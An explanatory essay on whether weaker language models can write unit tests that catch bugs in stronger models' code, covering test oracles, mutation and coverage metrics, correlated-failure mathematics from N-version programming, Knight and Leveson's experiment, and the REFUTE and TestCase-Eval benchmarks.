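# Whether weaker models can write tests that catch stronger models' bugs

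## What a test must do to catch a bug

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and checking the output. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many of these tests and much of the code being tested. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications on LLM-generated unit tests alone, meaning tests of a single function, method or class.

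The model that writes the program (the coder) and the model that writes the tests (the test writer) may differ in ability. A company may want a small, cheap model to check a large one's work. If the coder is the strongest model there is, every independent checker is weaker. Weak test writers may still be useful, because a test's verdict comes from running the program, which takes no skill. But someone has to choose the inputs and specify the correct results.

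### The input and the oracle

Chu and colleagues divide a unit test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and calls the code, and an oracle, which encodes the expected behaviour. In a test of a function max(a, b), the prefix supplies two numbers and calls the function, and the oracle checks the number it returns. An oracle can be a single expected value, but it can also be a trusted second program. William Howden's 1981 definition, quoted on the software testing website DevelopSense, covers any outside mechanism for checking output, including tables, hand calculations, simulations and informal descriptions of the design. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and notes that without automation a human has to do this.

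A small example shows why both halves matter. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, the paper that introduced a training method called UTGen, use a function that takes a whole number and returns the next larger palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions. Their faulty program gives the right answer on 120 and a wrong one on 123. The four-line program below is a stand-in for it, also right on 120 and wrong on 123, and its fault is that it counts down where it should count up:

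```
1  m = n + 1
2  while m is not a palindrome:
3      m = m - 1      (a correct program has m = m + 1)
4  return m
```

On input 120, the program sets m to 121, which is already a palindrome, so it skips line 3 and returns 121, the correct answer. On input 123, it starts at 124 and counts down to 121, but the correct answer is 131. A test writer who tries only 120 will miss the bug, however carefully they work out the answer.

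Picking 123 is not enough either, because the test also needs an expected value, and that value can be wrong. Write f(123) = 131 for the test that runs the function on 123 and expects 131. Two inputs and two candidate answers for each give four possible tests:

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| f(120) = 121 | passes | passes |
| f(123) = 131 | passes | fails |
| f(123) = 121 | fails | passes |
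| f(120) = 131 | fails | fails |

Only the test f(123) = 131 catches the bug and would accept a repaired program. The test f(123) = 121 accepts the faulty program and would reject the repair. The test f(120) = 131 rejects both programs because its expected output is wrong, so a developer who trusted it would look for an error on an input where the program works.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output on it differs from the correct program's output. It detects the fault if the faulty output also differs from what the oracle expects. A perfect oracle ensures that every triggered fault is detected, but with a poor one, a test can trigger a fault and still pass.

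*ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) sets out the standard account of how a test triggers a bug, the RIPR model. The test must reach the faulty line (reachability), the line must put the program into a wrong internal state (infection), the wrong state must carry through to the end of the run (propagation), and the tester must be able to observe the part that is wrong (revealability). Input 120 fails the first condition because line 3 never runs. Input 123 reaches the line, m takes a wrong value, and the program outputs that value. Whether the test then catches the bug depends on the expected value it compares with the output.

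Both kinds of miss turn up in real software. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write test suites for 165 open-source command-line applications, then ran the suites on copies with planted faults. One fault made a search command ignore the second file it was given. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file, so its test could not trigger the fault, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used two files and caught it. Another fault made a program produce a setup script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test triggered this fault by requesting the script, but it checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so the wrong script passed.

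### Measuring a whole suite

Studies mostly score test suites rather than single tests, and five measures recur. We can compute all five for one small suite. Suppose a model writes four tests for the palindrome function: f(120) = 121, f(123) = 131, f(45) = 55 and f(99) = 111. The last test is wrong, since the next palindrome after 99 is 101.

Run the suite on two correct programs that work in different ways, and on four incorrect ones:

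- a program that counts down, as above;
- a program that copies the left half of the digits over the right half, so that 123 becomes 121;
- a program that starts its search at n instead of n + 1, and so returns 121 when given 121;
- a program that compares only the first and last digits, and so takes 1201 for a palindrome.

The suite also needs mutants, which are copies of a correct program with a fault added on purpose. Each mutant changes one thing in the correct four-line program: it starts at n, starts at n + 2, counts down in line 3, or returns m + 1 in line 4.

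| Measure | Formula | All four tests | Without f(99) = 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | tests that a correct program passes ÷ all tests | 3/4 = 75% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Detection rate | incorrect programs that fail at least one test ÷ all incorrect programs | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| False alarm rate | correct programs that fail at least one test ÷ all correct programs | 2/2 = 100% | 0/2 = 0% |
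| Line coverage | lines that the suite executes ÷ all lines | 4/4 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Mutation score | mutants that fail at least one test ÷ all mutants | 4/4 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |

With all four tests in place, the detection rate is perfect but useless, because every program, correct or not, fails f(99) = 111. A detection rate should therefore be reported with a false alarm rate. To avoid the same problem in their mutation scores, Egashira and colleagues first drop every test that fails on the reference program (the program they accept as correct). Otherwise, a test that rejects every program would get a perfect score.

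Dropping the test loses a useful input, though. Of the four inputs, only 99 triggers the fault in the program that starts at n. If the model had written the correct expected output, 101, instead of 111, the suite would have caught three of the four incorrect programs and raised no false alarms.

The toy example also shows that when a task allows only one output for each legal input, a single wrong expected value makes the suite reject every correct program. A suite in which 99% of the tests are valid can therefore have a false alarm rate of 100%.

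Partial false alarm rates arise where the task leaves some behavior unspecified. Say the palindrome task covers only positive numbers, and a model writes the test f(−5) = 0. One correct program may return 0 and another may stop with an error message. Prasad and colleagues exclude such tests by defining a valid test as one with a legal input and an expected output that every correct program would return. Most experiments check tests against a single reference program, so a test like f(−5) = 0 can count as valid merely because that program returns 0.

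Papers also compute mutation scores under different rules, so a score from one paper can't be compared with a score from another until the reader has checked which rule each used. Hamidi and colleagues count a mutant as exposed, or "killed", when its output on some test input differs from the original program's output, regardless of the test's expected value. Under that rule the toy suite scores 100%, since input 99 separates the mutant that starts at n from the original (99 against 101), even though the test's own answer is wrong. Under Egashira and colleagues' rule, the same suite scores 75%. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) describes a still looser rule, weak mutation testing, in which a wrong internal state is enough to kill a mutant even if the output doesn't change. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark of unit tests for whole code repositories, gives each model an overall score and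 a score tied to passing tests, and the second is higher for all 14 models.

Coverage is the easiest of the five to misread. It records which lines ran (or, for branch coverage, which outcomes of each decision occurred), so it measures only whether the tests reach the fault. For example, a suite might have f(123) = 121 as its only test. On the program that counts down, this test executes all four lines and both outcomes of the loop condition, so coverage is complete. The program still passes, and the suite misses the bug, because the oracle is wrong.

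Tests with correct expected outputs can still miss a bug, even if they execute every line. The tests f(120) = 121, f(123) = 131 and f(45) = 55 are all valid, and together they execute every line of the buggy program that starts at n. The program passes all three because none of the inputs is a palindrome. How well coverage and mutation scores correlate with the detection of real errors is an empirical question, but Hamidi and colleagues found that high scores guaranteed neither triggering nor detection.

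### Three tasks under one name

"Test generation" covers at least three different jobs, and a model may do well at one and badly at another.

One job is to break a given program. The test writer sees the task and the program, and looks for a counterexample, which is a legal input on which the program fails. (Competitive programmers call this a hack, and hack success is the share of incorrect programs for which a model finds one.) A single counterexample is enough, and the model can read the code to look for weak spots. It may even be told that the code is incorrect, as in the prompt that Prasad and colleagues use.

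They score the result in three ways. For a generated test with input x and expected output y, a correct program r and a buggy program b:

- attack rate is the share of problems on which r(x) ≠ b(x);
- output accuracy is the share on which y = r(x);
- the joint score is the share on which both hold.

The attack rate does not depend on y, because the researchers' own correct program supplies the right answer. A high attack rate therefore shows that a model can find inputs that reveal bugs, but not whether it could have recognised the failures. Outside an experiment there is usually no correct program to compare against, so the joint score is the more relevant measure if the test writer must work alone.

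A test writer who has only the specification has no particular program to target. The suite has to guard against whatever mistakes a coder might make, including ones the test writer hasn't thought of, and the test writer has to supply the expected outputs. Egashira and colleagues set this task, whereas the five earlier benchmarks they list all gave the test writer an implementation or a runnable program. Not having the code does prevent the test writer from copying its errors.

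That danger is real in the remaining job, writing tests after reading code that may be faulty, as when a programmer asks an assistant to add tests to an existing file. The model hasn't been told that the code is wrong, and the code is the most detailed description of the function it has. A model that traces the counting-down program on input 123 gets 121, and if it assumes the code is correct, it writes f(123) = 121. Hamidi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models that have read faulty code tend to write oracles that match what the code does rather than what the task requires. In one of their own experiments, they therefore hid the code and gave the model only the triggering input and the task description.

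A faulty program can thus help a model write tests when the model is looking for a bug, because the code shows where to look. But if the model treats the code as correct, it takes the wrong expected answer from the code.

### What "weaker" means

Here, a weaker model is one that solves fewer problems in the same kind of coding task. Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, is a poor guide to which model is weaker. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, Prasad and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B, with about 7 billion parameters, solved 81.64% of problems, while the slightly larger Llama3 8B solved 54.43%. Release date is no better a guide, since companies release small, cheap models alongside or after their large ones.

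The size of the gap also depends on the task. On MBPP+, another set of short Python problems, the same two models scored 65.06% and 56.00%, a gap of 9 points instead of 27. A claim that one model is weaker than another should therefore specify the task, ideally the one on which the tests will be used.

A model's ability also varies with how much it reasons before answering, even though its parameters stay the same. When Egashira and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from low to very high, its mutation score rose from 31.3% to 46.5%, and the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40.

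I rank models by how well they write programs, because if I ranked them by their tests, weaker models would write worse tests by definition. The two rankings differ, at least near the top. In the same study, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 92.7% of the reference tests, against 91.8% for Claude Opus 5, but Opus's tests exposed 55.5% of the mutants, against 50.1% for Astra's. The two models are nearly tied at coding, so I wouldn't call this a weak model checking a strong one.

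## Three answers and the arguments for them

There are three plausible answers to whether a clearly weaker model can test a stronger one's programs. It may succeed, because running a program takes no skill and a single failing input is enough to reveal a bug. It may fail, because writing a test that separates a correct program from a nearly correct one takes as much understanding as writing the program. Or it may be good at catching bugs in general but still miss the few that a strong coder leaves behind.

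### Execution can make up for a weak tester

No practical amount of testing can show that a program handles every legal input correctly, but one failing input shows that it doesn't. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the REFUTE benchmark, asks models for one such input and checks it by running the code. The coder has to get every input right, but the test writer needs to find only one failure, by skill or luck, and its unsuccessful attempts use only computing time.

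A test result is also easy to check, unlike a written code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes the model that reviews every proposed code change in OpenAI's internal repositories. More than once, Trębacz thought one of its comments on her own code was wrong and found out only after an hour of study that it was right. A failing test gives a developer an input, the program's output and the output the tester expected. The developer can rerun the program and then has to decide which output is right. The developer can therefore use a weak model's test without trusting the model's reasoning.

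Sometimes the tester doesn't even need to know the right answer. In the palindrome task from the last section, the answer must be larger than the input. The program that counts down returns 121 when given 123, and a tester who has no idea that the right answer is 131 can still see that 121 is too small. (The same check would accept 141, so it can't replace a full oracle.)

Then there is the price of a try. Suppose that each test has a chance p of exposing a given bug, and that the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. All k tries miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so

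```
chance that at least one of k tries exposes the bug = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If a weaker model has a 10% chance of exposing a bug on each independent try, ten tries expose it 65% of the time and fifty tries 99.5% of the time. Five tries do about as well as one try by a stronger model with a 40% chance. If the weaker model costs a tenth as much per try, its five tries cost half as much as the stronger model's one.

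That calculation goes wrong when some bugs are harder to find than others. Take the four incorrect palindrome programs from the last section, and a tester who picks three-digit numbers at random and always knows the right answer:

| Faulty program | Share of three-digit inputs on which it fails | Exposed within 10 tries | Exposed within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts down | 90% | 100% | 100% |
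| Copies the left half | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Starts at n | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| Compares only the first and last digits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the four | 37.5% | 66.3% | 74.9% |
| Formula with p = 37.5% | 37.5% | 99.1% | 100% |

Ten tries expose about two thirds of the bugs, and no number of tries exposes more than three quarters. A researcher who measured only the average success rate of a single try, 37.5%, would expect ten tries to expose nearly all of them. The tries are independent for any one program, but for a program picked at random from the four, a failed try is a sign that the bug is probably one of the hard ones, so the next try is less likely to succeed than the first was.

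Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that two rounds of the same fault-finding method leave at least as many faults as they would if their misses were independent. The two numbers are equal only if every fault is equally hard to find. They illustrated the result with data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Some students read the code and others ran tests. On the second program, the average tester missed 49.3% of the faults. If misses were independent, two testers would both miss 24.3%, but a calculation from the miss rate of each fault gives 32.9%.

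Repeated tries by a language model can also fall short because a model given the same prompt fifty times may keep proposing the same few inputs, whereas random draws mostly differ from each other. Repeating an input doesn't make it more likely to expose a bug.

### A good test may take as much understanding as a solution

The last program in the table passes every three-digit test but fails on 90% of four-digit inputs. A tester who tried a longer number would probably expose the bug at once. To try one on purpose, though, the tester has to notice that a four-digit palindrome has a second pair of digits to compare. In a three-digit number the middle digit has nothing to match, so comparing the first and last digits is enough. A coder who had noticed this difference would not have written the faulty program, so the tester seems to need the insight that the coder lacked.

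The main argument against weak testers is that writing a discriminating test requires anticipating how a plausible program could go wrong, and a strong coder's bugs are only in places that take some understanding to see. Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that falsifying a subtly wrong solution can be harder than solving the problem.

The expected output raises the same difficulty. Given 1200, the faulty program returns 1201, and the tester has to know that the right answer is 1221. Anyone can work that out by hand. But to find the shortest route through a thousand towns, the tester may need a program, and a model that can't write a correct one can't get the answer that way.

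Writing more tests doesn't solve this problem, because a larger suite is more likely to include an input that exposes a bug, but also more likely to include a wrong expected output. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a wrong expected output, and each input has only one right answer, a suite of ten tests rejects every correct program 40% of the time, and a suite of fifty does so 92% of the time. Loose checks such as "the answer must be larger than n" avoid these false alarms but let more bugs through.

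A test writer can also misread the task. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that code, tests and expected outputs derived from one interpretation of a specification can agree with each other and all be wrong. They add that even a coder who has understood the task perfectly tests only the behaviour that came to mind.

Their experiment supports this. It used 46 planted faults and three stateful services, which are programs whose responses depend on earlier requests. The agents that built the services wrote correct programs, but their own tests missed subtle interactions. A second agent, which started without the builder's conversation or files, caught more of the faults, though it occasionally specified a wrong result. Using a model from another provider as the second agent did not improve the results further.

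The builders understood the tasks well enough to solve them and still wrote weaker tests, so understanding a task is not enough to test it well. The gain came from a fresh start, which a weaker model could also provide, but the experiment can't show whether a weaker model would have made good use of it.

Defenders of weak testers also reply that a tester doesn't need to target a particular bug. Experienced programmers test almost every program with a standard list of awkward inputs: zero, the smallest and largest legal values, a number made up of nines, repeated values, an empty list. A model can learn this list without knowing which item will matter for a given program. In the palindrome task, the list includes 99, which exposes the program that starts at n. The claim that testing is as hard as solving therefore holds best for bugs that the standard list doesn't expose.

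### Strong coders may leave the bugs that weak testers miss

A strong coder has also learned the standard list, so it will rarely leave a bug that the list exposes. This suggests that the bugs a weak tester catches may differ from the ones a strong coder makes. Researchers studying safety-critical software worked out the mathematics of a similar problem in the 1980s.

They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the programs vote on each output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that its cost was a major obstacle, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with them again. The method is attractive because if two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and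 fail independently, both fail on only one input in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic even if the teams never communicate. Imagine the whole population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program fails on x, so that θ(x) measures how hard the input is. Two programmers picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

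```
P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
```

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs from input to input. Independence would give only the first term, (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. As long as some inputs are harder than others, programs by people who never met will fail together more often than independence predicts.

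Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and causes no failures. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one of the programs fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

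Eckhardt and Lee draw both programmers from one population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Suppose that team A and team B use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. Then

```
P(both fail) = E[θA · θB] = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)
```

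The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two teams tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the teams' failures were independent.

The 2000 paper by Littlewood and colleagues carries the model over from programs to testing, by replacing inputs with faults and difficulty with the chance of missing a fault. The same step works for a coder and a tester. For each class of bug, let c be the chance that the coder leaves a bug of that class, and m the chance that the tester misses it. If the two are independent within a class, a bug of that class gets into the finished program with probability c · m, and averaging over the classes gives

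```
escape rate = E[c · m] = E[c] · E[m] + Cov(c, m)
```

An invented example shows how much the covariance can matter. Suppose each program gives the coder one opportunity for a bug, which involves a routine case in half the programs and an unusual combination of conditions in the other half.

| | Routine cases | Unusual combinations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder leaves a bug (c) | 1% | 19% | 10% |
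| Tester misses the bug (m) | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Bug escapes (c · m) | 0.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% |

The coder leaves a bug in 10% of programs, and the tester misses half of the bugs in an average class. If their failures were independent, the tester would miss bugs in 5% of programs. The true figure is 8.6%, and the covariance accounts for the other 3.6 points. Since 10% of programs have a bug, the tester misses 86% of the bugs that occur.

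The gap between 50% and 86% arises because 19 of every 20 bugs belong to the class that the tester rarely catches. A benchmark with equal numbers of planted faults from both classes, as might be used to compute a mutation score, would therefore overstate the tester's ability. The tester would catch 50% of the planted faults but only 14% of the coder's own bugs.

Dividing the escape rate by E[c] gives the share of actual bugs that the tester misses, which equals E[m] + Cov(c, m)/E[c]. This makes it easy to see what happens when the coder or the tester changes:

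| Coder leaves a bug (routine, unusual) | Tester misses it (routine, unusual) | Programs with a bug | Programs that escape with a bug | Share of actual bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 19% | 10%, 90% | 10% | 8.6% | 86% |
| 1%, 19% | 90%, 10% | 10% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 30%, 40% | 10%, 90% | 35% | 19.5% | 56% |
| 0.5%, 9.5% | 10%, 90% | 5% | 4.3% | 86% |

In the second row, the tester is just as weak on average, but its strengths and weaknesses are swapped. The covariance is now −3.6 points, and the tester catches 86% of the bugs. A model that is poor at routine cases and good at unusual ones would be an excellent tester for this coder, even though its score on a general benchmark would be mediocre.

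The third row pairs the original tester with a weaker coder. The tester now misses only 56% of the bugs, because the weaker coder makes many routine mistakes. More bad programs still get through (19.5%, compared with 8.6% for the stronger coder), so a company that moves to the stronger coder ends up with better software. But the tests contribute less to that improvement, and anyone who judged them by their record with the weaker coder would expect too much.

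In the last row, the strong coder makes half as many errors in each class, and the tester still misses 86% of them. So as a coder improves, its bugs become harder to catch on average only if it improves most where the tester is already good.

Ordinary debugging gives some reason to expect that pattern. As the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues explains, the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, and programmers fix them first. The faults that remain rarely cause failures. A strong coder that tests and repairs its own work before handing it over would leave the same kind of faults.

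But the covariance doesn't have to be positive. Eckhardt and Lee's result rules out a negative value only when both parties find the same things equally hard, and a coder and a tester do different jobs. The railway experiment produced both positive and negative values. In the second program, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one planted fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7% of that program's faults, but the estimate from the individual faults was 17.9%. On the first program the covariance was slightly positive, and the pair did a little worse than they would have under independence, missing 19.9% of the faults rather than 19.4%.

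These figures come from a few dozen students and sixteen faults, so they show that a negative covariance can happen but give little evidence of how common it is. They also compare two ways of finding faults that someone else planted. A language model that tests another model's code may have learned from much the same material as the model that wrote it, which would make a positive covariance more likely.

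### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known evidence that separate authors make the same mistakes is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results for each input.

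Each student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same bugs from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier project, and counted any difference as a failure.

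Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such inputs, a tenth as many, if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The students' shared surroundings at each university can't explain this, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

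About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs. One such fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these angles. A test writer with the same misunderstanding would be unlikely to try the input that exposes the fault.

Shared mistakes and shared failures are less closely linked than this example suggests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when numerical precision is limited. That mistake made two programs fail on the same input only eight times in a million. Conversely, programs with different mistakes can fail together if those mistakes affect the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the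 faults behind the joint failures.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the results for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the programs were small and written by students using a casual process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

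Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, and that these programs failed far less often than those in the one UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected to the comparison with the six-language study. A count of identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, they argued, and they found no sign that the study had tested independence. The study's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which they thought left the programs little room to differ.

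Knight and Leveson's strongest reply was a replication by a NASA team under Eckhardt, which included one of their critics, John Kelly. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the team reported the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson were therefore right on the narrow question of independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software with extreme reliability requirements. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that programs written by language models also fail on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures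 were independent.

A second program can still help. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a group of three with majority voting failed on 0.004%. The gain is smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently, and it varies. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues notes that some groups of three were less reliable than some of the single programs.

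If a test writer gets its expected outputs by solving the task itself, it is in effect writing a second program, so the experiment applies directly to testing. When the tester and coder make the same mistake on an input, the test passes and the bug goes unnoticed.

The evidence on the choice of inputs is thinner. In their reply, Knight and Leveson suggest that people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as programmers. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. But they acknowledge that nobody had data on whether any kind of testing affects related faults.

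One case in the experiment is relevant to a gap in ability. An Irvine student with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults whose failures coincided with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience. That is a single pair, but it shows that a large difference in experience does not guarantee different mistakes.

### The facts in dispute

The arguments above leave several questions that only measurement can answer.

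- **How often can a model break a program for a task that it can't solve?** If execution makes up for weakness, the hack success rate should be well above zero on such tasks, and it should keep rising with more tries. If a counterexample takes as much understanding as a solution, success should be rare and should level off early.

- **Can the same model supply the correct output?** If it can't, a weak tester that finds failing inputs is useful only if it can get the answer some other way, such as from a property of the output or a slow program that is easier to write.

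- **How quickly do whole suites get worse as the test writer gets weaker?** TestSuiteBench and similar benchmarks can measure this with planted faults. Whether their scores carry over to real errors depends on how closely the planted faults resemble the ones that coders leave.

- **Does one fixed tester catch a smaller share of a strong coder's bugs than of a weak coder's?** It should if coders improve most on the bugs that testers already find. Answering this takes real errors from coders of different strength, and false alarm rates for the same tests.

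- **Do testers miss the bugs that coders tend to leave?** This is the sign of the covariance, and it may differ between pairs of models. If it is negative for some pairs, a company would do better to choose a test writer for its different blind spots than for its average score.

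## Is finding a failing input easier than solving the problem?

In February 2025, results from the REFUTE benchmark suggested that finding a failing input is harder than solving the problem. Later experiments suggest that which is harder depends on the problem. Models solve easy problems more often than they find failing inputs for subtly wrong solutions to them, but on very hard problems they find failing inputs for many programs they could not have written.

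In almost all of these experiments, a reference solution supplies the correct outputs, so the model only has to find an input.

### REFUTE

Sinha and colleagues started with 647 problems from contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. They dropped 152 problems that allow several correct outputs or require interaction with a grader, and then 92 easy ones, which left 403.

For each problem, they picked one incorrect submission, chosen to be hard to break. Their first choice was a submission that had passed all the original tests before another contestant found an input that broke it. If there was none, they favored submissions that had passed many tests before giving a wrong answer, with a slight preference for those by expert authors. They excluded programs whose only fault was running too slowly or using too much memory.

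They then removed programs that a model could break without reading them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was given only the problem statement and wrote a generator of random inputs, which ran for up to a minute. These generators broke 58 of the 403 programs. Another 21 were removed because they contained a deliberate error, perhaps as bait for hackers. The remaining 324 programs make up REFUTE.

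Each model reads the problem and the incorrect program, and writes a script that should print a counterexample.

| Model | Estimated share of problems solved | Programs broken | Programs broken when also shown a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
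| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no estimate | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Three worked examples raised o3-mini's score only to 8.9%. Letting the models run code before answering helped DeepSeek-R1, which reached 8.6%, but not o3-mini.

The contrast between 48.7% and about 9% looks like strong evidence that falsifying is harder than solving, but the two numbers don't measure comparable things. To begin with, nobody asked o3-mini to solve these problems. Codeforces rates problems and contestants on the same scale, and Sinha and colleagues estimated the solve rate from the model's published rating r and each problem's rating p, using the standard formula

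```
chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((p − r) / 400))
```

A model rated 2130, like o3-mini, has an estimated 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2130 and a 9% chance of solving one rated 2530. These estimates are only as accurate as the model's rating, which is based on other problems.

Filtering out the 58 programs that failed on random inputs explains at most part of the gap. Even if o3-mini had broken all of them, its score on the enlarged set would be 86 out of 382, or 22.5%, which is still less than half of 48.7%.

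The choice of submissions probably explains more. A Codeforces problem can attract more than a thousand wrong submissions, and REFUTE uses one that is unusually hard to break. On the submissions that had passed every original test, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini found a failing input only about 4% of the time. The solve rate isn't lowered in this way, since the problems weren't similarly selected for difficulty.

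REFUTE also contains only human-written bugs, so it doesn't measure whether a model's own bugs, or another model's, are easier or harder to find. It does show that early 2025 models rarely found inputs that broke incorrect programs chosen for being hard to break.

### Reading a correct solution and running one

In REFUTE, showing o3-mini a correct solution let it break about 30 programs instead of 28, and two of the other models did worse with a solution than without one (last column of the table). If the models had failed because they couldn't solve the problems, a correct solution should have helped a lot. Apparently they also had trouble comparing two long programs and working out where their outputs would differ.

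A computer can do that comparison by brute force. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues asked each model to write a generator of small random inputs and a brute-force solution, which is a slow, simple program that's easier to get right. For example, to find the cheapest set of roads that connects several towns, a brute-force solution can try every possible set. With 20 roads, there are about a million sets, which a computer can check in seconds. The researchers then ran the brute-force solution and the incorrect program on random inputs until their outputs differed.

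The method did not raise the scores much. It broke 8.3% of the programs with o3-mini and about 4% with each of the other three models. On average, 35% of the searches ended in a false counterexample, usually because the brute-force solution was wrong. But with o3-mini, the search broke 6% of the programs that the model's earlier attempts had all missed, so the two approaches found partly different bugs.

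The scores improved when the models could use the reference solution in place of their own brute-force one:

| Model | Random search with its own brute-force solution | Random search with the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3.7% | 7.7% |

In the random-search experiments, DeepSeek-V3 broke about 50% more programs than DeepSeek-R1, although it is a far weaker coder. The share of programs it broke was also higher than the share of problems it could solve, which was 10.8% as estimated from its rating. When it could read the correct solution but not run it, it broke only 3.7%. The comparison with R1 may be a little unfair, because only the non-reasoning models received worked examples in the random-search experiments. Still, this is good evidence that running code can make up for a tester's weakness,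 provided the tester has a trusted program to run.

### More typical mistakes

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader sample of errors. Its benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 and 200 incorrect human submissions for each, or 100,000 submissions. These include programs that crash or run too slowly as well as those that give wrong answers.

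The benchmark has two tasks. In the fault-coverage task, the model is given only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs. Its score is the share of the incorrect programs that fail on at least one of them. In the fault-exposure task, the model is also given one incorrect program and has one attempt to write an input that makes it fail. Two experienced competitive programmers did both tasks on 20 of the problems.

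| Test writer | Coverage with 1 input | Coverage with 20 inputs | Exposure with 1 input, program shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 92.1% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 79.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.2% | 73.1% | 29.0% |

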